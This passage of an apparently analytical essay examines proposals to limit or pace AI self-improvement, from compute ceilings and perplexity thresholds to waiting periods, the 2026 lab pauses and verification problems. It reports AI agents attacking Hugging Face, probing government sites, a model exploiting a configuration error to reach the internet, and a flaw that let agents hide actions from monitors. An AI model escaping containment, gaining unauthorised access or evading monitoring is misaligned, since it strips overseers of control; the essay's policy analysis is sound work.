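| 1.8 | 6 times | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 27 times | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| 6 | 216 times | 4.6 × 10²² |
| 10 | 1,000 times | 10²² |

Four H100 chips could perform 4.6 × 10²² operations in eleven months. A regulator who kept lowering the ceiling would soon have to inspect small companies and university departments, and would lose the main advantage of counting chips.

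These figures may overstate the erosion. Past efficiency gains have been largest at the largest scales, so developers kept below a ceiling might find fewer of them. But automated research could speed up these gains, and a ceiling on each training run leaves a company free to use its remaining chips for experiments. A compute ceiling probably delays systems that need enormous training runs by some years, but it doesn't stop AI from improving AI below the ceiling.

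### Measuring ability instead

A limit could apply to the model's ability, which is what people worry about. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going past each threshold. At the first threshold, the test would be whether people can still monitor the model. OpenAI argues that people could be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond human understanding.

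OpenAI would base the thresholds mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it had eight equally likely options, so lower is better. A more efficient training method lowers perplexity even if compute stays the same, so better methods wouldn't weaken a perplexity limit the way they weaken a compute ceiling. A METR employee quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* considers perplexity much better than compute alone for this reason, though he isn't sure it is the right measure.

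Perplexity is hard to compare between companies because their models split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give a sentence a probability of 1 in 4,096. If one splits the sentence into four tokens and the other into six, their perplexities are 8 and 4, although they predict the sentence equally well. Regulators could correct for this by measuring perplexity per letter instead of per token, but other differences in data and training would remain.

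Perplexity also doesn't measure most of what a model gains after pretraining, the long first stage of training on text. Thezvi reads OpenAI's graph as showing that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar scores because nearly all the progress between them came from later training and reasoning. A limit on perplexity alone would not have stopped that progress. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts both criticisms. Outsiders also can't verify the published values, because OpenAI computes them with internal code. The company wants other tests alongside perplexity but leaves open who would enforce the limits.

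### Proposals to forbid automated research

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, signed a statement in Beijing on red lines for AI. One red line is that no system should be able to copy or improve itself, or create new systems of similar or greater ability, "without explicit human approval and assistance". To check compliance, the signatories wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds, and developers to show convincingly that their systems would not cross this line.

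The effect of the Beijing rule depends on how much a person has to do. Work at level 5 on Anthropic's scale, with nobody involved, would break the rule. Work at level 4, which Claude leads under a person's supervision, would arguably satisfy it, even if AI did nearly all of the work. The rule would therefore permit a very fast loop in which a person does little more than approve each step.

Treaty drafts go further. Miotti and Wasil (2023) proposed *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Such a cap would have to fall as training methods improved. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the race to superintelligence, published a 2025 draft titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring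 of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, which would take about five years to perform that many operations. To address the problem of improving methods, it would also restrict research into more efficient training.

Restricting research addresses the cause of the erosion, but it is by far the hardest part to enforce. Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre, whereas a better training method may be a page of mathematics. The restriction would also cover a lot of ordinary computer science, including work that makes harmless models cheaper.

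In the United States, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Such a ban needs a definition of superintelligence that a court could apply before anyone has built it.

### Proposals to pace it

The employees' letter "Pacing the Frontier", from July 2026, asks for much less. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that its 1,224 signatories worked at frontier AI companies and included senior executives. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by thezvi, stresses that they wanted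 the ability to slow down later, not a slowdown now. The letter therefore requests the means of checking that a later agreement would need, and sets no rules for companies to comply with.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. AI's growing ability to build its successors had sped up progress since about the summer, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned group of agents might do. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thinks the 2023 proposal for a pause made little sense because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, so he thinks an extra year or two would greatly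 reduce the risk.

He proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, as bank supervisors sometimes have. These evaluators would also check compliance with the other two steps. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states.

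NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* adds that Amodei favours checkpoints, where a model that reaches a set level of capability can advance only if there is evidence that it has specific safety properties. He also suggests limits on training compute and on using AI to improve AI, but thinks these are easier to circumvent than assessments of behaviour. *Coordinated Pausing* had earlier proposed a scheme in which evaluations trigger pauses, and cited a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that laboratories should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. By December 2025, 8 of the 12 company safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* included conditions for halting development.

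At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the plan into an outline for legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to audits and admit embedded evaluators, and a government could block models it considered unsafe. After training a new frontier model, a company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one. Amodei still considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

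### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused twice during the year, first after the attack on Hugging Face. On 18 August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had suspended frontier training and moved resources to safety. Only some training stopped, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). OpenAI restarted its largest planned run of reinforcement learning on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*.

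The second pause came in September. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* links it to agents that had examined government websites in unexpected ways. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) gives a different trigger, a research model that used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI cut off internet access and set teams of agents to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed, and training resumed on 1 October. Testing the repairs before relying on them was a sensible way to end the pause, although OpenAI both chose the test and judged the result.

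Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next flagship model from November to January, by at least six weeks, and said that no safety incident had prompted the decision. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers moved from improving capabilities to security, monitoring and related work, and that more than 100 other employees would follow. Smaller research projects continued and will make up for part of the delay. Amodei said he would extend the delay if security hadn't improved enough by January.

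Anthropic also adopted a short version of the proposed speed limit. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research meant to make later models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time.

The US government refused to slow development. In late September, President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. He also signed an accord on safety practices with six companies, but it is not legally binding.

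At the start of December 2026, companies were delaying particular steps, but nobody had stopped development as a whole. OpenAI was training again and had released GPT-6.2 models in November. Anthropic had released new models the same month, with one large training run on hold. Pachocki had called for a limit on the most powerful systems until people have reliable ways to control them, but Exame notes that this did not commit any company to stop.

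### How much time a wait would buy

If developers had to wait 60 days before using each new AI model, each wait would delay progress by less than 60 days, because research would continue with the previous model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested this rule in a simulation of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days in total, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. Researchers in the simulation lost little by waiting because the best model already in use was only slightly behind the new one.

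These numbers come from a single forecasting model and could be far off, but the explanation behind them is sound. It suggests that a 60-day wait would matter more if each new AI model were a large advance on the last, because companies would lose more by going without it. The rule would hardly slow companies that trained small improvements every few weeks.

Häggström had earlier compared the race to superintelligence to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he thinks Amodei is offering to slow to 85 km/h when the driver needs to stop. He supposes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude would reach the dangerous level. Even if all research stopped during a 14-day wait for each generation, the waits would add only 84 days.

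Anthropic calls its rule a first small step, and 14 days may be enough to find an obvious fault in a new model. But neither version of the rule provides the extra year or two that Amodei says would greatly reduce the risk. The case for slowing down rests on Wiener's point that people need time to understand what a machine is doing, and a few months is little time for problems that researchers have worked on for years.

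### Rivals who continue

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the main objection to slowing down in its title. In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides would be better off cooperating, but each gains by defecting whatever the other does. A company that pauses alone loses customers and staff to competitors that continue, and the dangerous system may arrive almost as soon. OpenAI says its September pause had "a real competitive cost" and that it decided to pause without knowing whether other laboratories kept to comparable standards. Anthropic had pledged in its safety policy to halt development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped that pledge for cases where it lacks a significant lead over a competitor.

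The objection that competition rules out delay is weaker for a company that is ahead. A company that leads by four months can wait six weeks and still lead. Anthropic, for example, delayed releasing Mythos by four months, which Amodei says probably used up a significant part of a lead of several months. Leads don't last, so a developer can use this option only now and then.

A longer slowdown requires an agreement. Competition law may forbid rival companies to agree on how fast they develop products, so Amodei wants limited exemptions for cooperation on safety. An agreement among American companies would not cover China, so Amodei also wants to preserve the American lead through tighter controls on chip exports, which would leave room to slow down at home. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi believes that the lead is larger than Amodei assumes, and wants him to say whether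 he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined. His answer would help distinguish worry about rivals from a belief that AI can be built safely anyway.

### Whether anyone could check

Outsiders can't confirm even the delays that companies have announced. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for pretraining or will see the day it starts. The best evidence of a delay is Anthropic's share prospectus, filed in October, which mentions one of more than a month. The blogger finds this credible because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The same reasoning suggests that it would help a little to make false statements about safety commitments equally risky.

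The 14-day rule is harder to check than a start date because it exempts research on safety, security and alignment, and Anthropic decides which work falls into those categories. For example, if a new model found a way to make its successors follow long instructions more reliably, they would be easier to control and also more useful for research. Staff could honestly describe that project as exempt from the rule or covered by it.

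An embedded evaluator could at least read the plans and ask questions about them. But according to thezvi, the laboratories have not given evaluators the full access that employees have, partly to protect trade secrets. He also doubts that risk reports and audits will have much effect, since a company can usually satisfy the letter of a requirement if that is all it wants to do.

Even full access may not be enough if AI agents do much of the work, because an evaluator who relies on a company's records will miss whatever they leave out. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) recommends that developers have robust tools to detect agents that misuse computing power, for instance by starting unauthorised training runs. In a pilot review in 2026, METR and Redwood Research found a flaw in OpenAI's internal system that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions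 from monitoring. OpenAI says it has since patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers have not verified this.

How easily countries can check each other's compliance with an agreement depends on what it limits. A very large training run leaves physical traces, such as a data centre and its electricity supply, but a two-month wait before using a finished model leaves none, so a government could break that rule secretly and gain an important advantage. Amodei expects agreements on safety tests and on dangerous uses, such as biological weapons, to be easier to reach than one on the speed of development. He is probably right, which would make the limit most relevant to self-improvement among the hardest to agree on.

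### The cost of delay and Clune's case

Slower progress also delays the benefits of AI. If those benefits include new medical treatments, some patients will die who would have lived without the delay. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease a few years before researchers found a cure.

Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much risk it removes. Suppose AI would bring equal benefits every year for 50 years, and a catastrophe would destroy them all. A delay of 126 days would lose about 0.7% of those benefits, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.7 percentage points. People who expect little danger, or who think the extra time would be wasted, can reasonably argue that it would not lower the risk that much. The calculation counts only lost benefits, so if a catastrophe also killed people, a smaller reduction in risk would be enough.

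Jeff Clune, who co-wrote the paper on the safety of open-ended AI with Ecoffet and Lehman, recently co-founded a company, Recursive Superintelligence, to build self-improving systems. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, he says he has lost sleep over the dangers but expects the benefits, such as cures for all diseases and an end to poverty, to outweigh them. He also believes that humanity will inevitably build self-improving AI, so the best thing he can do is help make it safe. He argues that self-improvement can make AI safer, because automated methods can find a model's weaknesses and help repair them.

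The argument from inevitability is weaker than it looks. Even if somebody will eventually build such a system, it matters whether that happens in two years or in twenty, because researchers could use the extra time to solve problems of control. Clune's conclusion follows if his company replaces a less careful one or if others copy its precautions, but a new company also adds competition, which could equally push others to hurry. Any developer that believes it is careful can make the same argument, whether or not it is.

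Clune's point about safety research is stronger. One of his examples, Rainbow Teaming (Samvelyan et al., 2024), automatically generates many different prompts that may make a model misbehave, faster than people could write them by hand. A general ban on automated research would hinder this work too. But searching for faults in an existing model doesn't require building a more capable one, and Anthropic's waiting rule already exempts such searches. Clune's argument therefore supports a limit that slows work on capabilities but lets automated safety research continue, provided that somebody outside the company can tell the two apart.
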